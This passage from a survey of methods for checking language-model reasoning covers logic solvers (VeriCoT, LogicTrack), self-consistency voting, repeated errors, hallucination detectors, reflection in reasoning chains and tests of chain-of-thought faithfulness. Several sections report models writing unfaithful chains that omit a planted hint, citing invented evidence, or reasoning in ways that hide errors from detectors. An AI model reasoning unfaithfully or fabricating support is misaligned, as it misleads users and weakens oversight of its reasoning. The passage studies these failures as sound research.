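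On questions from BeliefBank, ConCoRD raised one model's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. It raised a larger model's F1 from 85.5 to 93.1 and its consistency from 87.1% to 94.7%. Mitchell and colleagues also ran the solver with BeliefBank's own rules in place of the second model's judgements. Compared with using those judgements, this made the smaller model's answers more consistent (93.4%) but much less accurate (an F1 of 86.2).

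ConCoRD also raised accuracy on questions about images, from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. Consistency rose too, but on that test Mitchell and colleagues counted a group of answers as consistent only if every answer in it was right. Correcting enough answers necessarily raises that score, so it isn't separate evidence about consistency.

Both of these systems used something REFLEX lacked, either rules written by people or a separately trained second model. Their questions also came in large groups about the same animal or picture, which gave a solver more information to use.

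### Translating a chain into logic

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks the chain of thought that a model has already written, whereas REFLEX builds the network of beliefs that it checks. VeriCoT translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, including statements that begin "for all" or "there is". A solver then tests each step against everything established so far.

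The solver first checks whether the earlier statements imply that the step is false (contradiction). If they don't, it checks whether they imply that the step is true (entailment). Many steps are neither contradicted nor entailed because they rely on something unstated. For these, VeriCoT prompts a language model for premises that would support the step, taken from the question, a document or common sense. It translates the premises, drops any that contradict the earlier statements, and tests for entailment again.

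In Feng and colleagues' main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob.

| Step in the chain | Premise that supports it | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
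| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
| Charlie qualifies | None needed | – |

In logic, the second step becomes age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18, and its premise becomes:

for all x and y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

The step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the third step follows because everyone 18 or younger is also under 21. The last step combines the other three. If its conclusion had instead been that Charlie does not qualify, the solver would have found a contradiction.

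The example also shows that a solver applies premises literally. If the second step had given the age as "at most 15", the solver would find the step unsupported, because the premise in the table sets only an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with an age of 15 or less. Feng and colleagues write that the check would report a contradiction, but that would require another premise, such as that a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

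VeriCoT sorts failures into three types, and the paper gives a full example of each:

- **Contradiction.** A chain about delivering drugs through certain channels in cell membranes said that they admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). It then concluded that they admit large molecules, which are heavier than that.
- **Ungrounded.** In a puzzle about animals, a chain said that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats anything. No available premise supported the second claim.
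- **Untranslatable.** A chain about tax law remarked that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's version of logic can't express a mere possibility.

All three chains had already reached the right answer. The model rewrote them after feedback from VeriCoT, and all three then passed, so the revisions changed the reasoning but not the answers.

### Repairing chains and filtering them

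Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ProofWriter has invented logic puzzles whose facts and rules are all in the prompt. BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about US tax law. When a chain failed, they gave the model the solver's findings and asked it to revise:

| | Chains that passed: before | After revision | Accuracy on all questions: before | After revision | Accuracy of passing chains: before | After revision |
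|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 60.1% | 75.8% | 74.1% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 33.4% | 81.4% | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 25.2% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 87.0% | 85.5% |

Across the three datasets, about 124 more of the 1,107 chains passed. The number of right answers fell by about 7 on ProofWriter and rose by 2 on BioASQ and 5 on SARA, so the total barely changed.

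Feng and colleagues emphasise a different score, the share of all chains that both pass and reach the right answer. On ProofWriter, this score rose from 42.5% to 54.1% after revision because more chains passed. It is useful to someone who wants verified answers, but it does not show that accuracy fell over the same revision.

The check is much better as a filter, at least on ProofWriter. Before revision, 94.1% of the chains that passed had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all chains. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers for the 400 puzzles:

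| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain passed | 170 | 11 |
| Chain failed | 133 | 86 |

A user who accepted only the answers that passed would see an error rate of about 6%, down from 24%. But the filter would withhold 133 right answers along with 86 wrong ones.

The same table shows why the check barely helps with repair. Revision applies to the 219 chains that failed, and about 61% of those already have the right answer. By the break-even formula, the model must fix wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong for revision to raise accuracy. To be useful as a filter, the check only has to fail wrong answers more often than right ones, and it does so by a wide margin.

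The feedback also contains no new evidence about the answer. It can identify an unsupported step, but the model can respond by deleting the step or finding another route to the same conclusion. This is harmless when the conclusion is right, as in the three published examples, but when it is wrong, revision can produce a better argument for it. Revising chains until they pass therefore makes the filter somewhat less reliable. On ProofWriter, the check rejected 89% of wrong answers before revision and about 77% afterwards, and the number of wrong answers among the passing chains rose from about 11 to 24.

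The filter was also weaker on the other two sets. On BioASQ, 84.3% of passing chains were right, but so were about 80% of failing ones. On SARA the figures were 87.0% and about 79%. Only 86 chains passed on BioASQ and 56 on SARA, so chance could explain either gap.

We would expect this pattern if consistency predicts accuracy mainly when the premises are reliable. In a ProofWriter puzzle, the statements in the prompt are true by definition, so a valid chain of reasoning from them must reach the right answer. A biomedical chain can pass a consistency check even when it relies on a misread abstract or a false "common sense" assumption.

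### Why most chains fail the check

Even after revision, most of the BioASQ and SARA chains failed. The most common problem by far was that VeriCoT couldn't find premises to support a step. Some of those steps were leaps in reasoning, but others were asides that the answer didn't depend on, like the remark about what the other animals eat.

Searching for premises helps a great deal. Without it, only 3.3% of ProofWriter chains and 2 of 367 SARA chains passed. All the ProofWriter chains that passed had the right answer, but one of the two SARA chains had the wrong answer.

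Natural Program, the format that makes a model cite the premises for each step, relies on a model to judge whether a step follows. VeriCoT uses a solver for this, which makes no errors of logic. But a model still translates the reasoning and supplies the premises, and the solver can't check whether the translation or the premises are correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a pass proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises.

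The cell-membrane example shows how a faulty translation can get through. The revised chain passed, although a human reader would see that it still has its original problem. In its formulas, the channels still admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, large molecules are still heavier than that, and one type of these channels admits large molecules. The last step includes the claim that this type of channel exists, so the formulas can all be true only if there are no large molecules. The formulas don't include a claim that large molecules exist, so the solver finds no contradiction.

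A bad translation can also cause the opposite error, making a sound step fail. *SymDiag* (2026) runs quick tests for impossible types and immediate contradictions to check whether an apparent reasoning error comes from the translation.

Feng and colleagues used another language model to judge the premises. It approved 87% to 96% of those attributed to the question or a document, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. These figures are hard to interpret without human ratings, because a judge can make the same factual errors as the model that wrote the premise. In Ada's closed-book question, for example, the model could supply the false premise in Chain B and the judge could approve it.

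Accuracy after revision was 0.4 to 1.5 points lower on all three sets when the feedback included the judge's opinions than when it contained only the solver's findings.

### Using the filter to choose training data

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on chains written by Claude. They trained one version on randomly chosen chains and another on chains that had passed the check. They then gave the second version preference training on pairs of chains for the same question, teaching it to favour the chain that passed over the one that failed.

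| Training | ProofWriter: passed | ProofWriter: accuracy | BioASQ: passed | BioASQ: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 47.5% | 22.8% | 77.4% |
| Random chains | 24.6% | 47.3% | 22.9% | 78.5% |
| Chains that passed | 23.2% | 51.1% | 22.9% | 79.7% |
| Chains that passed, then preference training | 27.8% | 51.8% | 26.8% | 79.4% |

Training on chains that had passed the check gave higher accuracy than training on random chains, but did not improve the pass rate. Feng and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the filtered data containing more right answers, so the check was useful here for the same reason it works as a filter. Preference training, which directly rewarded passing, raised the pass rate by 4 to 5 points but changed accuracy by less than a point, up on one set and down on the other. The BioASQ differences amount to only a few questions, but the ProofWriter gain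 from filtering is about 15 questions out of 400.

### Checking each step as the model writes it

VeriCoT checks the chain only after it is complete, when later steps may already depend on an early mistake. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step with a solver before the model writes the next one. If a step scores too low, the model gets a short description of the problem and rewrites the chain from that point.

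They tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning questions, which makes 56 combinations. The share of steps that failed the solver's check fell in 52 of them. Among those 52, accuracy rose in 28, fell in 17 and stayed the same in 7. Some of the changes were large:

| Model and question set | Unverified steps before | Unverified steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
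| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37.5% | 23.8% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SARA | 39.1% | 9.9% | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| Gemini-2.5, FOLIO | 75.6% | 27.8% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46.3% | 16.1% | 61.9% | 54.6% |

These results are more encouraging than VeriCoT's, since accuracy rose more often than it fell and a few of the gains are too big to be noise. But the amount the steps improve poorly predicts the change in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's steps improved about twice as much on LogiQA as on ProofWriter, yet its accuracy fell by 7 points on LogiQA and rose by 26 on ProofWriter.

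It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from checking the logic. LogicTrack scores each step on whether the solver can prove it and whether its premises come from the question or are acceptable common sense. Hu and colleagues tested each score separately on SARA. With the premise score alone, Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.0 points in accuracy, but its share of unverified steps rose from 39.1% to 48.8%. With the solver score alone, it gained 9.6 points and its share of unverified steps fell to 7.9%. Accuracy was therefore almost the same even though the two scores had opposite effects on the share of unverified steps. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because LogicTrack lets the model retry and the baseline was a single ordinary chain.

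The strongest results come from puzzles where a program can track every consequence. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model solve logic-grid puzzles one claim at a time, such as "Alice's pet is a cat". A program rejected any claim that contradicted the accepted ones and automatically filled in whatever followed. Accuracy rose from 0% to 97% on 35 puzzles, but the program does much of the solving. When Usmanova and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that guidance on which claim to make next was a key part of the method, while the consistency check was a backup.

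### Consistent across wordings

Some studies measure whether a model's answers to separate questions are consistent with each other, without examining its chain of thought. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four rewordings of each, using devices such as double negatives. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it answered all five versions correctly.

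GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3%. With its reasoning setting on high, consistency rose to 85.4% while accuracy on the original wording fell to 96.0%. The accuracy figure covers only one of the five versions of each question, so the drop doesn't mean the model's answers got worse overall. The consistency score is a stricter accuracy score, since a model that gave the same wrong answer to all five versions would fail it.

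For the larger GPT-5.4, more reasoning left consistency at 86.6% and lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92.9%. Almost all of the drop came from questions about "all" and "some". The model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" on 119 of the 250 questions of this kind, compared with 5 without reasoning. When Gu and Chen left those questions out, consistency was 97.7% with reasoning and 85.7% without, and accuracy was 99.7% both ways. Accuracy had almost no room to rise in that comparison, so a flat accuracy score doesn't always mean that the extra consistency was worthless.

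### Consistent and wrong

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model's answers agree with each other and whether they agree with reality. It describes a model whose answers could be perfectly consistent but still useless, because it places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

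Researchers asked 12 models to compare every pair of items in a list, such as which of two historical figures was born first or which of two US states lies further east. If a model answers that A came before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer must be wrong. The inconsistency score estimates how many answers would have to be reversed to remove every such loop, as a percentage of the largest number possible. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1% on recent historical figures and 9.5% on ancient ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 3.7% and 14.7%. Smaller models often scored above 50%, and none of the 12 was consistent on every task.

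Lin and colleagues then tried to repair the answers in two ways. The first method puts the items in an order that fits most of the answers and reverses the answers that don't fit. The second gives each item a position on a line and adjusts the positions to fit the answers as well as possible. Both methods produce a perfectly consistent order, because items on a line can't form a loop.

The accuracy of the original answers limited the accuracy of the repaired ones. The first method produced a map of the US from GPT-4o's answers that resembled the real one, with some states out of place. The map it produced from Qwen2-7B's answers was just as consistent but close to random. Lin and colleagues concluded that neither method fully ensures both consistency and agreement with reality.

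In a separate test, they took the true order of the states and reversed some of the comparisons at random. When they reversed only a few, the second method recovered almost the whole order because the correct comparisons far outnumbered the wrong ones. But a model's real errors may not be random. Lin and colleagues noticed that many models had trouble comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. If a model got these comparisons wrong every time, it would reverse east and west throughout. Its map would be a mirror image of the real one, and neither method would find any contradictions in it.

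## Sampling experiments that compare several chains

Checking a single chain for contradictions misses errors that are consistent with each other. Self-consistency instead compares several chains for the same question and takes a vote among them. If a model gets a subtraction wrong in one chain, it will probably get it right in others, so disagreement between chains can reveal the error.

### Voting among chains

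Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method and sampled 40 chains for each question. In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the question asks how far he rode between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it always picked the likeliest next word. When it chose words with some randomness, it wrote one chain that subtracted both distances from 60 and another that put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both chains reached the correct answer, 25.

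The method assumes that right answers agree and wrong ones scatter, because a problem usually has one right answer and many ways to miss it. For PaLM-540B, this held well enough for voting to raise accuracy on all of these sets:

| Question set | Single chain | Vote among 40 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
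| StrategyQA (yes-or-no, several facts needed) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no, closed-book) | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| HotpotQA (closed-book) | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The gains were largest on mathematics, but voting also helped on closed-book questions, perhaps because the model recalled a fact in some chains but not others. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern as the number of samples grew, with voting accuracy rising from 32.8% to 38.3% on the competition problems in MATH and from 70.9% to 73.1% on TriviaQA.

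The gain from voting among 40 chains apparently depends on the chains varying enough for their errors to differ, not just on their number. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of producing 40 chains with LaMDA-137B, a weaker model, on GSM8K. Voting among chains that differed only because the examples in the prompt were reordered raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting among randomly sampled chains raised it to 27.7%.

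Because the vote counts only final answers, a chain that reaches the winning answer can contain false statements. Asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city named Albany, PaLM put the Georgia city's population at about 88,000 and that of Albany, New York, at about 95,000. Neither figure is exactly right, but the New York city is larger, so the chain's answer of "no" was correct.

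### When the wrong answers agree

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times and gets it right 8 times. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) calculate how often a vote among nine of those answers, picked at random, would be right. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all different, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. A single answer is right 40% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy whether voting will help.

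With enough samples, a vote selects the answer the model gives most often. Agreement therefore shows how consistently the model gives an answer, and it is evidence that the answer is true only if the model's most common answers to questions of that kind tend to be right. If the model most often gives Ada's birth year incorrectly as 2000, extra samples make that answer more likely to win the vote.

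Wang and colleagues found that agreement among samples was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found a much weaker link for two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question 64 times. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was right 28.6% of the time, which is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing and slightly lower than when its samples agreed less.

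Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of individual questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. For example, if 30% of a model's samples are right and 50% share one wrong option, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a large vote is almost never right. The largest gains were bigger than the largest losses. For Qwen, accuracy fell by 47 points on the worst-affected question and rose by as much as 66 points on a few others.

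Voting among several samples has few errors to correct when a model is nearly always right. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the admission test for US law schools. On a set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 got about 98% to 99% right with a single sample. A vote among five samples added almost nothing for the strongest models, because their few errors tended to recur in all five.

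Voting should help more when a model has more knowledge of the subject, since its most common answer is more likely to be right. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, compared Google's Gemma models with versions that had extra medical training. The medical versions were 4.6 percentage points more accurate when answering directly and 15.7 points more accurate with a vote over five chains. The voting condition also added step-by-step reasoning, so voting may account for only part of the wider gap.

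### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that voting can't fix. They recorded each model's answer with randomness turned off, then sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error.

They then tested a detector that groups a model's samples by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so chance is 0.5. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on repeated errors.

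A poor score was inevitable because Tan and colleagues had selected the repeated errors for their lack of disagreement. The score can fall below chance because some right answers vary between samples, which makes them look more suspicious than errors that never vary. Other kinds of detector also did worse on repeated errors, which is more informative. Asking Llama whether its answer was true scored 0.76 on varying errors and 0.63 on repeated ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

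Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes, so disagreement between samples is less useful for finding those mistakes.

A second model can help detect repeated errors, since it may have learned different things. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier that used a second model's activations, the score on Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

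Newer models may have more errors in common. Bahuguna describes a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions in several wordings. The two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Agreement between different models is better evidence than agreement among one model's answers, but different models can still share a misconception.

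### Switching reasoning on and off

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests whether reasoning itself makes errors more alike. Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in training and size, which makes the effect of reasoning hard to isolate, so the paper uses Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. The 8B and 32B versions answered each problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

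Althoubi measured how alike the errors were with a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. Suppose a model gives five wrong answers, four alike and one different. The four matching answers contribute 4 × 3 = 12 and the different one contributes 1 × 0 = 0, so the index is 12 / (5 × 4) = 0.6. It would be 1 if all five matched and 0 if they were all different.

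The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The last two columns show the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right:

| Benchmark | Model | Collision index: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Under half right: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
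| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The first three benchmarks are competition mathematics with open answers. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, so wrong answers often match simply because there are few options. Those options were the same in both modes, so the rise on these two sets shows that reasoning does more than shrink the range of answers a model can think of.

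Reasoning also reduces the number of errors, so the two averages in each row come from different problems. To allow for this, Althoubi compared the two modes only on problems where each made at least two errors. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that all nine were in the same direction. These results come from two models in one family.

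Overall, voting did not work worse with reasoning on, though we might expect it to. When most of a model's samples are right, the vote is almost always right too, no matter how similar the errors are. That similarity matters only on the remaining problems, and there were fewer of those with reasoning. On average, fewer than half of the samples were right on 36.9% of problems without reasoning and on 13.6% with it.

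On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for four models without reasoning and 1.1 points for four with it. The reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to begin with; voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, voting gave the right answer 14.4% of the time without reasoning and 9.8% with it. The lower rate with reasoning fits the higher collision index, but the difference could be chance.

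SelfCheck gives more weight to chains that pass its checks. Althoubi tested weights that take less computation, such as the probability a model assigned to its answer, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None clearly beat a simple vote, and the weighted and simple votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. This may be because models assign high probability to nearly everything they write. Bahuguna found that when a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer, the odds in favour of the sample's own option were typically still at least 780 million to one.

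### Chain of thought and hallucination detectors

Writing out reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight hallucination detectors on four models, with and without three kinds of chain-of-thought prompt. On MMLU exam questions, a step-by-step prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6%. But the probability the model assigned to its answer predicted less well whether the answer was right, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.76.

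Detection got worse in 440 of the 768 settings tested (57%). Part of this effect could come from chain-of-thought prompts correcting the errors that were easiest to detect and leaving the harder ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because detection also got worse for an error that the prompt didn't fix. One model wrongly said that Earth is closest to the Sun in summer, with and without the prompt. The detector gave this answer a high hallucination score without a chain of thought, but only an average score with one.

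Performance declined most for detectors that ask the model to judge itself. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and gave a wrong answer, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Performance declined less for detectors that compare samples. On the same question, a few samples gave the right film, *The Kentuckian*, so comparing them showed some disagreement. Comparing samples loses this advantage when every sample repeats the error.

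### Regenerating the end of a chain

A more recent method tests how easily a chain's answer changes. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain after three-quarters of its length and had the model write a new ending. If the model reached the same answer again, that answer got a full vote. If the new answer was different, both answers got a smaller vote, as little as one-eighth in one version.

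Each of five reasoning models reproduced its right answers more often than its wrong ones on each of four mathematics and science benchmarks. On olympiad-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. The gap was much smaller for Nemotron2-9B, which reproduced 45.0% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones on the same questions.

This difference can let a minority answer win. Suppose a model writes 100 chains for a question with two possible answers, and 30 chains are right and 70 are wrong. A simple vote picks the wrong answer. At GPT-OSS-120B's rates, about 20 of the right chains and 16 of the wrong ones would give the same answer again. Each chain whose answer changed would add the same small vote to both answers, so the right answer would win.

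The method reached nearly the same accuracy as simple voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, even counting the tokens for the new endings. It had no advantage for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where simple voting already got almost 97% right.

Some wrong answers are stable too. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 95.5% of its right ones. Iwase and colleagues didn't test closed-book recall of simple facts, where cutting the chain late could be a disadvantage. In Chain B, the false birth year is in the first line, so it would remain in the context when the model wrote a new ending. The model would probably answer "yes" again, and the wrong answer would get a full vote. A new chain would at least give the model another chance to recall the right year.

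## Studies of whether the written check affects the answer

Reasoning models usually check their work without being prompted to. Partway through a chain, the model reaches an answer, writes something like "let me double-check", and goes over the problem again. But a passage can read like a check without affecting the answer. Some researchers have looked for an effect by comparing the model's answers before and after each such passage. Others have altered the prompt or the chain to see whether the answer changes.

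### After the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, compared the answers within 3,427 chains from each of eight open reasoning models. The models had 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the problems came from five sets of competition mathematics. A separate language model read each chain and recorded every line that gave an answer to the problem, right or wrong. People reviewed 426 of these candidate answers and agreed with about 94% of the extractions.

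Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and they sort reflections into five types. For a problem whose right answer is 15, the types might look like this:

| Type of reflection | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a right answer | 15 | 15 |
| Keeps a wrong answer | 12 | 12 |
| Corrects a wrong answer | 12 | 15 |
| Replaces one wrong answer with another | 12 | 9 |
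| Spoils a right answer | 15 | 12 |

The model kept its existing answer in over 90% of reflections, and corrections usually made up less than 2%. Kang and colleagues report that reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, although the average token counts in their appendix give about 15% to 41%. With those extra tokens, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first answer and the final one.

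The 2% figure understates the effect of reflection because a model with a right answer often restates it several times. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per chain, which means about six reflections. Its accuracy there rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, which removed two-thirds of its errors. Yet the net gain of 5.2 right answers per 100 chains equals only about 0.9% of the nearly 600 reflections in those chains.

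Here are the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | AIME 2024: first answer | Final answer | MATH-500: first answer | Final answer | All five sets: first answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| Magistral-Small | 83.8% | 84.2% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 82.1% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 81.2% | 84.7% |
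| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4% | 78.5% | 90.9% | 93.9% | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 52.1% | 85.2% | 90.8% | 61.5% | 64.4% |

On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 went from 24 wrong answers out of 500 to 8, a gain of only 3.2 percentage points that removed two-thirds of its errors. The improvement took about half the tokens in its reasoning chains, which anyone who relies on its answers would probably accept.

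Reflection helped much less on AIME 2024, a harder set. Kang and colleagues also found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, which they took as a sign of misplaced effort. But reflection helped more on the easy problems. Errors on easy problems may often be slips that a model can catch by rechecking, whereas a model that lacks the right method for a hard problem will probably still lack it on the second attempt.

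Some of the measured gain may come from extraction errors. If the extractor mistook an intermediate number for the model's first answer, the first answer would count as wrong and the final one as a correction. An extraction error rate of about 6% is large enough to matter when the gains are 3 to 5 points.

A further experiment by Kang and colleagues gives more direct evidence because it removes the reflections. They trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and made Qwen3-8B stop thinking at that point. This reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. They then added a classifier that reads the question and allows up to three candidate answers on problems where reflection is likely to help. This raised average accuracy to 81.8%, with a smaller token reduction of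 24.5%. The detector sometimes stops in the wrong place, which may account for part of the accuracy loss, but the results roughly match the comparison of first and final answers.

All of these problems are mathematical. On factual questions, a model may follow its first answer with made-up evidence for it, as gpt-oss-20b did with the date of a fellowship.

### Training on chains with more reflection

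Kang and colleagues investigated why models improve when trained on long chains full of reflections if those reflections rarely change the answer. They collected chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each chain, cutting it after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write a short conclusion for each. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, using 28 million tokens per run.

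Training on the longest version of the chains from Qwen3-8B gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Corrections contributed more with chains from DeepSeek-R1, at 1.15 of the 3.8-point gain. Reflection in the training data therefore mainly taught the models to get the answer right at the first attempt in both cases.

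The training sets had the same number of tokens, so the set with the longest chains covered only 3,405 questions, while the set with the shortest covered 6,754. The models learned more from the longest chains even though they saw about half as many problems. Kang and colleagues suggest that a chain with several reflections shows several ways to solve the same problem, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

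They tested whether a model can learn to correct itself by imitation. For about 6,000 problems, they had one chain in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of correcting chains in the training data from none to all. The trained models' chance of following a wrong candidate answer with a right one, which is h in the break-even formula, stayed between about 4% and 6% with no upward trend, and accuracy barely changed.

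Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two cases examined. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 points in a 32B model, while the contribution from reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Training did not reward the checking itself in either case.

### Testing whether the chain produced the answer

Comparing candidate answers can't show whether the model used the steps it wrote before the first one. It may have reached that answer before writing any of them. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the chain, a property called faithfulness, by changing something and observing the effect on the model's output.

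Suppose the prompt gives Ada's birth year as 2003, and the model correctly answers that she could not vote in 2019 because she was 16. The main tests would work like this:

| Test | What the researcher changes | Sign that the chain is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds "A professor thinks the answer is yes" to the prompt | The answer becomes "yes", and the chain never mentions the professor |
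| Edited chain | Changes "she was 16" to "she was 20" | The answer is still "no" |
| Truncated chain | Cuts the chain before the subtraction and asks for an answer | The answer is already "no" |
| Counterfactual question | Changes the birth year in the question to 1999 | The answer is still "no", although the chain gave her age as the reason |

None of these signs is conclusive. A model given "she was 20" may correct the error because it conflicts with 2003, which is good reasoning. A model that can subtract without writing the steps will still get from 2003 to "no" when its reasoning is truncated, but it may use the written subtraction when there is one.

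### Planted hints

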